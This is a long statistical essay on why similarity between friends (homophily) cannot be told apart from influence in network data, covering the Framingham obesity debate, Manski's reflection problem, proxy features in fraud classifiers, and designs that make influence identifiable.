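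The table already includes both people's earlier behaviour, so there is nothing left to control for, and a bank a thousand times larger would see the same proportions. The savings story is contrived, but a similar one can be constructed for any process of influence between separate pairs. One can treat the timetable each person ends up following as a trait they had all along, and suppose that ties formed between people with those timetables. An analyst may have excellent reasons to reject such a story, but those reasons come from knowledge of people and money, not from the records of ties and behaviour.

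### Whether the premises hold

Recording more characteristics of each person does not fully separate similarity from influence. In a study that Shalizi and Thomas treat as one of the best of its kind, Aral and colleagues followed the spread of an online service among users of an instant-messaging network. They used 46 characteristics of each user to match people who had been exposed to the service through a contact with similar people who had not. The effect of any other characteristic that shaped both friendship and adoption would still have been counted as influence.

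The severity of this problem depends on the behaviour. In *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, Ogburn (2017) thinks it may be possible to list and measure every relevant trait for some infectious diseases. She considers this nearly impossible for body weight, since friends might share a love of sugary snacks, a view of what bodies should look like, or an admiration for the same celebrity. Money laundering seems closer to body weight in this respect. However, the analyst needs to record only the traits that shape the ties or the traits that shape the behaviour, because either set closes the confounding path.

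Data on earlier behaviour may not solve the problem either, because a lasting trait may not yet have affected that behaviour. Ogburn gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends in September because injuries have forced both of them to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee gains weight later in the year. Their weights in September would have revealed nothing, because the injuries had not yet had time to affect them. Anyone who didn't know about the injuries would see only that Lee's weight gain followed Pat's.

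Another fair objection is that the theorem doesn't give the size of the bias. The bias is a product of link strengths, so if each of the three links in the linear example were 0.2, it would be only 0.008. "Generically confounded" means that the bias is zero only by coincidence, but it can still be negligible. In practice, it isn't always negligible. In *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026), estimates for a network of 153 people gave a simple and consistent picture, which changed when the researchers adjusted for latent homophily.

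The diagram's assumption that behaviour does not create ties is, if anything, too generous for the networks that banks and police forces use. A joint arrest ties two people together because of what the police believe they did, and a payment between two money mules may itself be the laundering. Clark's diagram makes the same assumption, and he points out that the diagram is wrong wherever the outcome later shapes the ties.

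Even without latent homophily, shared surroundings could still be mistaken for influence. Ogburn's example is a pair of students who move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery shop and the gym. One student gains weight at once, and the other does so only during the winter exams. Their surroundings can produce the same sequence of weight gain as influence would, whether or not the students chose each other.

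### Manski's reflection problem

Economists had met a related problem long before. Manski (1991) examined it in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper whose published version of 1993 became the standard reference. He asked whether data on behaviour can show that people respond to the average behaviour of their group. He called this response an endogenous effect and distinguished it from an exogenous effect, which is a response to the group's characteristics. For example, a teenager may be more likely to drop out of school because many schoolmates drop out (an endogenous effect) or because many schoolmates come from poor families (an exogenous effect).

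The two are hard to separate even if nobody chooses their group and every relation is linear. Let a pupil's test score be

$$y = \beta\,\bar{y} + \delta\,\bar{z} + \gamma z$$

where *z* is the parents' years of schooling, a bar marks the average over the class, *β* is the effect of classmates' scores and *δ* the effect of classmates' backgrounds. (Chance variation is left out.) The class average has to satisfy the same equation. Averaging both sides and solving gives

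$$y = \gamma z + \frac{\delta + \beta\gamma}{1-\beta}\,\bar{z}$$

Suppose the data show that a pupil's score rises by one point for each year of schooling the pupil's own parents have, and by another point for each year of schooling in the class average. Then *γ* is 1 and the fraction is 1. These values fit both *β* = 0.5 with *δ* = 0, where pupils respond only to each other's scores, and *β* = 0 with *δ* = 1, where they respond only to each other's backgrounds. Tutoring half the class would help the other half in the first case but not in the second.

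Manski named this the reflection problem because the group's average behaviour reflects its members' behaviour. He also proved that a researcher who does not already know which groups people belong to cannot infer this from their behaviour. For example, if a researcher records pupils' ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the hypothesis that pupils respond to the average behaviour of others with the same ability and ethnicity, and that ability itself has no effect. If the researcher defines the group differently, the same data will fit the hypothesis that the group has no effect.

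Shalizi and Thomas note that Manski's argument doesn't quite settle the matter for networks. The pupils in Manski's example all respond to the same group average, whereas each person in a network has their own contacts. This extra detail helps with the reflection problem. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) recounts how Bramoullé and colleagues used friends of friends to separate the effects, and finds that the method can become weak in dense networks. But latent homophily remains an obstacle even when the reflection problem has been solved.

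### The obesity study

Much of the argument about friends and influence has been about data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has examined residents of a Massachusetts town and their descendants for decades. Its staff kept handwritten sheets naming each participant's relatives and a close friend so that they could find people again for the next examination. Christakis and Fowler (2007) used these sheets to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people between 1971 and 2003. They reported in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* that obesity seems to spread from person to person.

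They predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from the person's age, sex, education and earlier obesity, together with a contact's obesity at the same examination and the one before. They included the contact's earlier obesity to account for homophily. The table gives their estimates of how much a person's chance of becoming obese rises when a contact becomes obese. For the third row, they reported only that the result was not significant, so the figures come from a critique, Lyons (2010), *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*.

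| The contact is | Increase in the chance of obesity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual friend | 171% | 59 to 326% |
| A friend whom the person named | 57% | 6 to 123% |
| A friend who named the person | 13% | −28 to 68% |
| A brother or sister | 40% | 21 to 60% |
| A husband or wife | 37% | 7 to 73% |

Immediate neighbours had no detectable effect, and friends who lived hundreds of miles apart resembled each other as much as friends who lived close by. Christakis and Fowler took this as evidence against shared surroundings, such as a new restaurant in the area, and it is good evidence on that point. Lyons further concludes that an association which does not weaken with distance fits homophily better than influence, since distant friends seldom see each other eat. But Christakis and Fowler had suggested that what spreads is an idea of acceptable weight, which might not need frequent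 meetings, so the distances alone cannot show whether homophily or influence is responsible.

The study controlled for homophily using the contact's earlier obesity, and Pat and Lee show what that misses. In a later defence, *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), Christakis and Fowler agreed that their model assumes no homophily on unrecorded traits beyond what the recorded ones capture. They regard this as an ordinary assumption for observational research, and it is, but the disagreement is over whether it is reasonable here.

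Cohen-Cole and Fletcher tried to show that such methods can find contagion where there is none. They applied similar methods to acne, headaches and height among American adolescents and found that these seemed to spread too. Christakis and Fowler replied that the results for acne and headaches missed the usual threshold for significance, that all the effects were small, and that the adolescents had reported their own height and symptoms, which friends might well influence. They also cited VanderWeele's calculations of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away each result. The findings on obesity and giving up smoking were reasonably robust, and those on happiness and loneliness were less so, while a weak factor could explain those on acne, headaches and height. These calculations are probably the best defence of the obesity result. They are consistent with the theorem,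 since someone must still judge on other grounds how much latent homophily is plausible.

### One-sided friendships

Christakis and Fowler also used the direction of friendship, since one person can name another as a friend without being named in return. They reasoned that if a hidden common cause made two friends gain weight together, it should not matter who had named whom. If people imitate those they look up to, a person's weight should follow that of a friend they named more than that of a friend who named them. The estimates fit the second pattern. A friend becoming obese was associated with an estimated increase in a person's own risk of obesity of 171% when each had named the other, 57% when only the person had named the friend, and 13% when only the friend had named the person.

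Lyons's simplest objection is statistical. The confidence interval for the 57% estimate includes 13%, and the interval for the 13% estimate includes 57%, so the data do not show that the two effects differ. Christakis and Fowler replied that the same ordering recurs across several behaviours and in another data set. This is a reasonable response to the concern that the ordering arose by chance, but it does not rule out homophily as the explanation.

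Homophily can produce the ordering by itself. Suppose, as Lyons does, that everyone names the person most like them. Two people who name each other will tend to be especially alike, so mutual friends rank highest. The friend a person names is also at least as similar to them as anyone who names them. Ogburn gives a version with a third student, Lou. Pat names Lee, the only other injured runner Pat knows, but Lee has met Lou, who has exactly the same injury as Lee, and names Lou instead.

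This explains the top of the ordering better than the rest. When a study includes both people in every one-sided friendship, the analyses in both directions use the same pairs, so the correlation is the same. The regression coefficients can still differ if the people who are named vary less than the people who name them. For example, if the correlation is 0.3 and the namers' standard deviation is 1.2 times that of the people they name, the coefficient is 0.36 for predicting the namer from the named and 0.25 for the reverse. The named friend then appears to have more influence, even though neither person has influenced the other.

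Shalizi and Thomas built a simulation on this idea. Each of 400 people gets a hidden trait between 0 and 1, drawn at random. Potential friendships are more likely between people with similar values. Each person then names one potential friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the scale, so a one-sided friendship usually points from someone more extreme to someone more average. The behaviour starts as a curved function of the trait, plus a little noise:

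$$Y_i(0) = (X_i - 0.5)^3 + \text{noise}$$

At each of two further steps it rises by 0.4 times the trait, again with noise. No one's behaviour depends on anyone else's.

They then predicted each person's final behaviour from that person's previous value and the two earlier values of the people they had named and the people who had named them. They repeated the exercise 5,000 times, drawing new people and ties each time. The gap between the two directional coefficients was positive in about 77% of runs, compared with the roughly half one might expect without influence, so a standard significance test on the gap would find influence too often.

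A gap in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence of influence. The simulation does not reproduce the Framingham numbers, though. Shalizi and Thomas report that the named friend's coefficient was negative in 4,010 of the runs, whereas it was clearly positive in the obesity study. They say they did not choose the settings to make the effect large, and that adding more past values to the regression shrinks the imbalance without removing it.

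In their 2011 defence, Christakis and Fowler accept that the argument from direction becomes less reliable if people who get named differ systematically from people who name them, and if the trait relates to behaviour differently in different parts of its range. They doubt that either condition holds to a large extent in real social life, though the first seems plausible, since some people are more popular than others. They also cite a simulation study by Iwashyna and colleagues in which their regression method detected influence reliably, even when people chose friends by an unobserved characteristic related to the outcome. This is encouraging for the kinds of network simulated, but the data cannot establish whether the Framingham network is one of them.

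### What a classifier's weight on contacts means

None of this makes a classifier's predictions worse. A classifier estimates how often people with given inputs turn out to have the label, which is identifiable because it is a property of the recorded data. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a model would learn that a customer who did not start in year one, but whose contact did, has a one in three chance of starting in year two. This is correct in both histories, and a test on held-back customers would confirm it. Christakis and Fowler say much the same about their finding that people resemble even their friends' friends' friends. That fact alone allows better-than-chance prediction, but it is not by itself evidence of influence.

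The prediction is reliable only while ties keep forming in the same way. Suppose the bank starts a referral scheme that assigns contacts at random to a new group of customers. In the history with influence, a customer assigned a contact who already forwards money still has a one in three chance of starting to do so. In the history without influence, the new tie is uninformative, so the customer has the same chance as anyone who did not start in year one, which is 60 in 1,800, or 3.3%. The model's prediction is therefore right in the first history but ten times too high in the second, even though its test results were the same in both.

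So a large weight on flagged contacts does not show that flagged people corrupt their contacts, or that cutting the tie would protect anyone. It is also not evidence that the person has a particular trait. In the history with influence, the customers who started late were no different at the outset from those who never started. They started because someone near them showed them how. In the other history, the tie does reveal something about them, but the records don't show whether it is dwindling savings, a shared moneylender, a willingness to break the law, or any other trait that would have produced the same ties and behaviour. An investigator who takes Ana's score as a sign of dishonesty has chosen one of these explanations without evidence from the model.

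The distinction matters in practice for parents. In *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"*, a blog post about the proof, Shalizi (2010) observes that it makes sense to keep the two friends apart if Joey's example is the danger. But if they are friends because they are alike, the friendship is only a clue to what the child is already like, and separating them achieves nothing.

A graph neural network cannot separate similarity from influence any better than a simple count of flagged contacts can, because training adjusts its weights to fit the same records. The weights on a person's own characteristics can mislead too. Shalizi and Thomas also simulated people who merely copy their friends' choices, and found that a trait with no effect on those choices came to predict them.

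## How a trait comes to predict behaviour it does not cause

A bank could drop every relational feature from its classifier and score customers only on their own records. The customers' contacts might still affect the scores, because a personal trait such as occupation or home town is also a clue to whom someone knows. If a behaviour spreads between people who know each other, the trait can predict the behaviour without affecting it.

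### What makes an input a proxy

A proxy is an input that predicts because it stands in for something else that the model lacks. More exactly, let *X* be the input, *Y* the label, *Z* the missing quantity and *W* everything else the model has. Then *X* is a proxy for *Z* if

$$P(Y\mid X,W)\neq P(Y\mid W),\qquad P(Y\mid X,Z,W)=P(Y\mid Z,W)$$

and if changing *X* alone would leave *Y* as it was. In other words, *X* helps the model, it would stop helping if the model had *Z*, and it has no effect of its own. Real inputs often satisfy the equality only roughly.

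The last condition separates a proxy from a cause. Suppose recruiters advertise for money mules in a chat group, and members who reply start to launder money. Once a bank knows who replied, group membership doesn't help it predict who launders money, so membership satisfies both formulas. But joining was a cause of the laundering, because people who stayed out never saw the advertisement. If people had instead decided to launder money before they joined, membership would be a proxy for that decision, and the bank's records could look the same.

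Whether an input is a proxy or a mere correlate can depend on the model's other inputs. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, surveyed about a thousand American coffee drinkers and found that 16% of liberals preferred lattes, compared with 9% of conservatives. In a regression, the coefficient on liberal ideology was 0.08. It stayed at 0.08 when they added the number of nearby coffee shops, income or gender, but fell to 0.01 when they added nationalism, measured by questions such as whether American culture is superior to others. They suspect that nationalists avoid foreign-sounding products. Ideology is therefore a proxy for the nationalism score in a model that lacks it, but a mere correlate in a model that includes it. Liberals still drink more lattes, but once the model has the nationalism score, knowing that someone is liberal barely improves the prediction.

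A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well on the training population but fails elsewhere, so an input can be both a proxy and a shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide, which predicts how bright the night will be because the moon affects both. The tide is likely to remain a useful proxy. Laboratory readings that stand in for a patient's underlying condition, an example in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), are less dependable. These readings improve predictions while the link holds, but can make predictions worse if a hospital changes how it takes the measurements. It may be impossible to tell from the original data which kind of proxy the model has found.

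### Copying among friends

In the second half of their paper, Shalizi and Thomas simulate a population in which a trait becomes a proxy by accident. Each person has one of two fixed types, and people of the same type are more likely to be friends. A fair coin toss sets each person's initial choice of black or red. Choices then change by a rule that does not depend on type. At each step, a random person picks a random friend and copies that friend's current choice or, very rarely, takes the opposite one.

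After 3,000 steps, one colour had visibly become associated with one type. Shalizi and Thomas regressed choice on type at several points in the run. The coefficient became statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. The coefficient stayed much closer to zero in a comparison network with the same average number of friends but no homophily.

The homophily in such simulations can be strong. In an earlier run, described in Shalizi's online notebook *Assortative Social Networks and Neutral Cultural Evolution*, two people of the same type had a 9% chance of being tied, compared with 1% for people of different types, so about nine in ten ties joined people of the same type. In the comparison network, every pair had a 5% chance.

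Shalizi (2009) explains the mechanism in *Homophily, Contagion, Confounding*. A person's type helps predict who their friends are, and therefore what those friends have chosen. Since people copy their friends, type also helps predict what the person will choose.

Differences between the types arise by luck, and homophily makes them last long enough for a survey to find. Suppose that, by luck, 70% of the first type and 30% of the second currently choose black, and that nine in ten of everyone's friends are of their own type. If friends are typical of their type, the next person of the first type to copy a friend will choose black with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. For the second type, the figure is 34%. The gap among these new choices is 32 points instead of 40, so copying tends to close the gap, although luck in who copies whom can widen it again or reverse it. Without homophily,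 both figures would be 50%, and the gap would close about five times as fast.

Shalizi and Thomas argue that being of one type can hardly be an indirect cause of choosing black in particular, because the association between type and colour can reverse within a single run. A person of the other type would have had other friends and might have chosen another colour, which could be a reason to call type a cause, but at most type explains why the two groups differ.

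The distinction could matter in discrimination law. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a definition by Prince and Schwarcz under which proxy discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the outcome, possibly through an unmeasured variable. To apply this definition here, a court would have to decide whether the characteristic's influence on who someone's friends are is a sufficient link.

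### Two groups that never meet

A reader can work out the result by hand if the two types never befriend each other and nobody ever takes the opposite choice. In a group of two friends, the coins agree half the time, and then neither friend changes colour. Otherwise, whoever moves first copies the other, and each is equally likely to move first. The pair therefore ends up black half the time and red half the time. A larger group also keeps copying until everyone agrees, provided that ties connect all its members. Because the rule treats the colours alike, the larger group also ends up each colour half the time.

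| First type | Second type | Probability | Association between type and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | All black | 1/4 | None, since everyone chose the same |
| All red | All red | 1/4 | None, since everyone chose the same |
| All black | All red | 1/4 | Perfect |
| All red | All black | 1/4 | Perfect, with the opposite sign |

Type therefore predicts choice perfectly half the time, and the correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative. With 100 people in each group, a test that treated them as 200 independent cases would give a perfect split a probability of less than one in 10⁵⁸. The actual probability is one half, because the data contain only two independent outcomes, one for each group.

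If a few friendships connect the groups, pure copying eventually brings everyone to the same colour, so the association is temporary. According to the notebook, it may still last a very long time. Shalizi and Thomas included the rare opposite choices so that the process would never stop.

Real people can produce reversals like these. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues randomly divided American Democrats and Republicans among ten separate "worlds" and asked for their views on 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one of these worlds was less likely to agree in another. Between pairs of these worlds, the party more likely to agree differed 49% of the time, about as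 often as chance would produce. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among later participants. The gap in the two worlds where participants could not see the other answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with it.

The experiment is good evidence that a strong association between party and opinion can be an accident of who spoke first. It is weaker evidence that existing political divisions are accidents, since Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled views. Participants were also influenced by a display of party support instead of by friends. The display showed which party was leading but not by how much, so, as *The marginal majority effect* points out, a tiny lead had the same effect as a large one.

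### Any two imitate the third

The copying model gives the last of three results from Shalizi and Thomas about homophily, influence and individual causation, meaning the effect of a person's own trait on that person's behaviour. Any two of these together can produce the pattern expected from the third.

| What is really happening | What it looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily and individual causation | Influence | Thrill-seekers befriend each other, and each jumps off bridges for their own reasons |
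| Homophily and influence | Individual causation | People befriend their own type and copy friends, so type predicts choice |
| Influence and individual causation | Homophily | Colleagues at randomly assigned desks copy each other's running habit, and running makes them fit |

The first row shows the confounding behind the main theorem. In the last row, anyone who surveys the office a year later will find that colleagues who sit together are similarly fit, and may conclude that fit people sought each other out. This confusion is easier to clear up than the other two, because measurements from before the desks were assigned would show no resemblance. It also cannot arise for traits that behaviour does not change, such as country of birth.

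Researchers disagree about why liberals drink more lattes than conservatives. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, examined 22,572 correlations in the US General Social Survey and found that demographic characteristics alone could not explain most of the lifestyle differences between liberals and conservatives. In their simulations, homophily and influence turned very small affinities between ideology and lifestyle into large differences. Mutz and Rao's explanation, that nationalists dislike foreign-sounding drinks, does not involve social networks. Their regression supports it but doesn't rule out copying among friends, because a person's nationalism also helps predict who their friends are and what those friends drink.

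### A classifier without the network

An analyst with data on social ties can try to remove the false effect of type by including friends' earlier choices in the regression, as Shalizi suggests. This correction isn't possible for a classifier trained only on personal records. If 70% of the first type and 30% of the second choose black during training, the classifier will learn to predict black for the first type and red for the second, and it will be right 70% of the time. If the fashion then reverses, the same rule will be right only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A classifier that used friends' current choices would keep working, because people would still be copying their friends. Removing relational features can therefore make a model less reliable without making its judgements any more about the individual.

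In a bank's classifier, the trait might be an occupation. Suppose a method of laundering money spreads by word of mouth, and one of the first people to use it happens to be a courier with many courier friends. A classifier trained that year will learn to treat couriers as a risk, although nothing about delivering parcels leads anyone to launder money. If the method then dies out among couriers and spreads among kitchen staff, the classifier will keep flagging innocent couriers and miss the kitchen staff who launder money until investigators have labelled enough new cases to retrain it.

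In the talk *The curly fry conundrum* (2014), the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck proposes a similar explanation for the finding that people who "liked" a Facebook page about curly fries tended to be intelligent. Her hypothesis is that someone intelligent started the page or liked it early, and that it then spread through that person's friends, who were likely to be intelligent too. A model could then use the "like" as a proxy for a position in the network without any data on friendships. The talk does not claim that anyone had traced this spread in the data.

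Political surveys provide more systematic evidence. *Network Effects in Blau Space* uses the homophily principle to estimate what sort of people each respondent in the American National Election Study probably talks to. Including this estimate sometimes substantially reduced the apparent effects of standard sociodemographic variables on political attitudes. One would expect this if those variables were partly proxies for respondents' contacts, but the evidence is indirect because the method estimates the contacts rather than observing them.

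### Fewer independent cases than people

The 200 people in two separate groups provided only two independent outcomes. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever linked cases resemble each other, even if nobody copies anyone else.

Jensen and Neville (2002), in *Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning*, used 1,383 films to demonstrate how a trait can come to predict an outcome it does not cause. They tried to predict which films had earned more than $2 million in their opening weekend. In each of 1,000 trials, they gave a random yes-or-no attribute to every film, studio, director, producer and actor, and recorded which kind of attribute had the strongest association with receipts. Because the attributes were random, each of the five kinds should have ranked first in about a fifth of the trials.

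| Random attribute of the | Trials won, real receipts | Trials won, receipts assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Director | 5.9% | 21.8% |
| Producer | 7.3% | 17.4% |
| Actor | 7.2% | 18.6% |
| Film itself | 5.4% | 20.8% |

Random attributes of studios looked the most predictive because only 128 studios made all the films, and films from the same studio tended to earn similar amounts. When a random attribute happens to match one successful studio, it matches many successful films. Earnings were even more similar among films by the same director, but a typical director had made far fewer films than a typical studio.

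Jensen and Neville proved that if all of a studio's films had the same outcome, a test of a studio attribute would be only as informative as a test on 128 independent films. They estimated the actual figure at 36, but they consider this almost certainly too low because it is smaller than the number of studios. For directors, producers and actors, their estimates ranged from 851 to 1,164.

A standard formula gives a feel for the size of the effect. If *n* cases fall into equal groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the labels of two members of a group, then for a feature that all members of a group share, the data are worth about

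$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 1,000 customers, 20 at each of 50 employers, and a correlation of 0.3 between colleagues, this is 149. A bank that tests whether some characteristic of the employer predicts fraud has much less evidence than its thousand customers suggest. Jensen and Neville had met the same concentration of links in data on mobile phone fraud, where many phones called the same few numbers. Estimating the uncertainty of each feature did not solve their problem, since neither of the two ranking rules they based on those estimates significantly improved the selection.

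Characteristics that differ from person to person are also affected. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, simulated two unrelated characteristics that each spread along the same ties, then regressed one on the other with a method that assumes people are independent. The true slope was zero, so 95% confidence intervals should have contained zero in about 95% of runs. They did in 94.8% of runs when Lee and Ogburn first shuffled one characteristic among the people, but in only 88.6%, 79.2% and 71.0% as the dependence grew stronger. At the strongest setting, 29% of tests would have shown an association between the unrelated characteristics. The estimates varied 2.4 times as much as the standard formula implied, as if more than four-fifths of the cases were missing.

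Lee and Ogburn distinguish this from confounding. A common cause pushes the estimate in the same direction in every network, whereas here the errors have a random sign and average out to zero over many networks. In their most extreme simulations, the correlations clustered near −1 and +1, much as in the example of two separate groups. A bank has only one network of customers, so it can't average the errors out. Lee and Ogburn warn that predictions for people outside the sample also get worse. A test on held-back customers from the same network may miss the problem, because the same chance correlation is present among them.

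To detect such dependence, they recommend Moran's *I*, a statistic from geography. It is the product of two contacts' deviations from the average, averaged over all ties and divided by the variance. For the flags in the network of Ana and her five fellow customers, it is 0.5. To judge whether that is high, one can keep the ties fixed and move the two flags. There are 15 ways to place them, and the actual placement, on Ben and Eli, gives the highest value. The probability of getting it by chance is one in 15, which is only suggestive in such a small network.

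Lee and Ogburn applied the test to a simplified version of the Framingham obesity analysis, using siblings, and found strong dependence in the outcome, the predictor and the regression residuals. They stress that this result undermines the assumption of independence but cannot show whether the published conclusions are true or false.

Corrections for this dependence exist, but they require detailed knowledge of its structure. When Lee and Ogburn supplied the exact pattern of dependence in their simulated data, the confidence intervals became largely accurate again, but a slightly wrong pattern made them less accurate. In a Framingham analysis of heart size, a correction based on the recorded ties left strong signs of dependence. *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables* (2025) notes that many existing methods address dependence in a single variable, although the outcome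 and the exposure often both follow the network. *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects* (2026) reports that adjusting for summaries of the network generally does not remove the false associations, and proposes matching people within the network so that the comparison resembles a randomised experiment.

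## Assumptions and designs that make influence identifiable

The proof that similarity and influence are confounded applies only when the data consist of ties and behaviour alone. A researcher can separate the two by adding something else, such as a fuller list of traits, a theory of how the network formed, a contact who could not have exerted influence, or an experiment. Each addition depends on its own assumption, and the resulting estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

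### Recording enough traits

The most direct assumption is that the data contain every trait that shapes both ties and behaviour. A researcher can then compare two people with the same recorded traits, only one of whom has a contact who has taken up the behaviour, and attribute any difference in their behaviour to influence.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, made this comparison for Yahoo! Go, a mobile phone service launched in July 2007, using Yahoo's instant-messaging network of 27.4 million users. They used the 46 characteristics, including how many pages of sport, news and finance each user viewed, to estimate a propensity score, the probability of having a friend who had adopted the service. They matched users with and without such a friend on this score, dropped the poor matches,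 and counted how many in each group adopted.

In the first two-week period, people with an adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but about three times as likely as matched users. For people with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one. Aral and colleagues describe these errors as overestimates of 300 to 700%, although an estimate three times the correct size is, strictly, 200% too high.

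The random comparison was least accurate just after the launch, because early adopters resembled each other more than later ones did. It also made each additional adopter friend seem more influential than the last, a pattern that disappeared after matching. Friends were far more likely than chance would predict to adopt within two days of each other. Some researchers had taken such timing as a sign of influence, but it was misleading because friends who adopted on the same day were also unusually alike.

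Over the whole period, Aral and colleagues attribute at most 49.8% of adoptions by people with an adopter friend to influence. They reason that if 100 such people adopt and 50 of their matches do, about 50 of the 100 would have adopted anyway. The figure is a maximum because it still includes the effects of advertisements that reached both friends and of unrecorded traits that are not correlated with the recorded ones. Calling it a maximum also assumes that any remaining bias is upward, which is likely where people befriend others like themselves but is not guaranteed by matching.

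In *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data*, Liu (2026) shows how stronger assumptions let a researcher estimate effects that other methods cannot. Liu studies how political participation is affected by U-Bridge, a service that lets Ugandan villagers contact local officials by anonymous text message. Methods that take the network as given cannot estimate how having two friends who adopt the service would affect a villager who has only one tie. Liu averages over the networks that could have formed and estimates this effect from similar people with more ties. This requires assuming that the recorded traits account for both who is tied to whom and who adopts. The method estimates the overall effect of adoption on adopters and those around them, but it does not isolate the part that spreads from one person's behaviour to another's.

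### Checking the adjustment against an experiment

Researchers normally have to rely on judgement to decide whether they have adjusted for enough traits. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) could check this in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* because Facebook had run an experiment on the same behaviour. Facebook randomly selected a small share of pairs of users and web links, and hid from each user any news-feed story about a friend sharing that link. Users who saw such a story went on to share the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users from whom it was hidden, so seeing a friend's post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

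Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised comparison group with 677 million ordinary cases in which the user had seen no such story. They estimated propensity scores from various sets of inputs and compared users with similar scores, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do.

| Inputs used for the adjustment | Times as likely to share after seeing a friend's post |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
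| Age and gender | 22.4 |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All 3,719 inputs | 7.4 |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 |

Adjusting for the full set of inputs removed 97% of the error, and the adjusted estimate's 95% interval, from 6.7 to 8.2, includes the experimental result. This is the best evidence that adjustment can work. But age and gender, which most studies have, hardly helped, while a single measure of nearly the same behaviour in the past accounted for most of the reduction in error.

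Such a measure is useful only if people have a history of the behaviour. For the fifth of websites that were least popular before the study, the estimates were similarly biased whichever set of inputs was used. Yahoo! Go was new when Aral and colleagues studied it, so their matching may have left more confounding than the length of their list suggests. A bank studying a new method of laundering money would have the same problem. Eckles and Bakshy also caution against extending their result to obesity, which develops slowly through many separate behaviours.

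### Estimating the hidden trait from the ties

If nobody has recorded the trait, the network itself may reveal it. People who befriend their own kind form clusters, and a person's cluster could stand in for the missing trait. Shalizi and Thomas suggested this as a way around their own theorem, and Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that it works under certain conditions. Their model of behaviour is, in essence,

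$$Y_i(t+1)=\alpha_0+\alpha_1Y_i(t)+\beta\sum_j A_{ij}Y_j(t)+\gamma C_i+\text{noise}$$

Here *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if people *i* and *j* have a tie and 0 otherwise, and *β* is the influence the researcher wants to estimate. *C* is a person's location in the network, a hidden quantity that determines the probability of a tie with anyone else. Traits that affect behaviour but are unrelated to location can stay in the noise term.

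In the group model, *C* is membership of one of several groups, and the probability of a tie depends only on which groups the two people belong to. The researcher first runs an algorithm that sorts people into groups according to their pattern of ties. Group membership then goes into the regression as an extra input, and the coefficient on contacts' behaviour is the estimate of *β*. With *n* people, the probability that the best algorithms misplace anyone at all is at most about

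$$n\,e^{-cn}$$

for some positive constant *c*. The bias in *β* shrinks exponentially too.

The invented example of the thrill-seekers shows roughly how accurate the sorting must be. Nobody influenced anybody in that example, yet Ian was 6.5 percentage points more likely to jump if his friend Joey had jumped. Suppose an algorithm labels people as thrill-seekers or not, making errors at random. If it labels 90% of people correctly, the false effect is still 1.9 points among those it labels thrill-seekers and 3.3 points among the rest. At 99% accuracy, these figures fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

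Near-perfect sorting requires many ties. Shalizi and McFowland keep the probability of a tie between two people constant as the network grows, so a customer with ten contacts at a bank of a thousand customers would need 10,000 at a bank of a million. In real networks, the number of contacts grows much more slowly. If the average number stays fixed, some people may have no contacts, and below the threshold that Mossel, Neeman and Sly found, sorting people into two equal groups from ties alone does no better than chance. In the extreme case of the 1,000 separate pairs of bank customers, each customer has exactly one contact, so the pattern of ties does not show whose savings were running out.

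In the latent-space model, *C* is a point in a continuous space, and two people are more likely to have a tie the closer together they are. The researcher has to know the geometry of the space and the formula that turns distance into probability. The researcher then finds the positions that make the observed ties most probable and includes each person's estimated coordinates in the regression. The estimates are never exact, but if all of them lie within a distance *ε* of the truth, the remaining confounding is of order *ε*². Because *ε* can shrink towards zero as the network grows, the bias vanishes here as well, though the proven rate is slower than in the group model.

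Shalizi and McFowland acknowledge that the network must have formed exactly as one of the two models describes, and that the researcher must know which one, along with the number of groups or the geometry. Any lasting trait that affects behaviour must be either fully captured by location or unrelated to it. Influence must also add to the other effects instead of interacting with them. They know of no method for a hidden trait that is partly a group and partly a position. In a network of any given size, the bias can be arbitrarily large if the hidden trait affects behaviour strongly enough.

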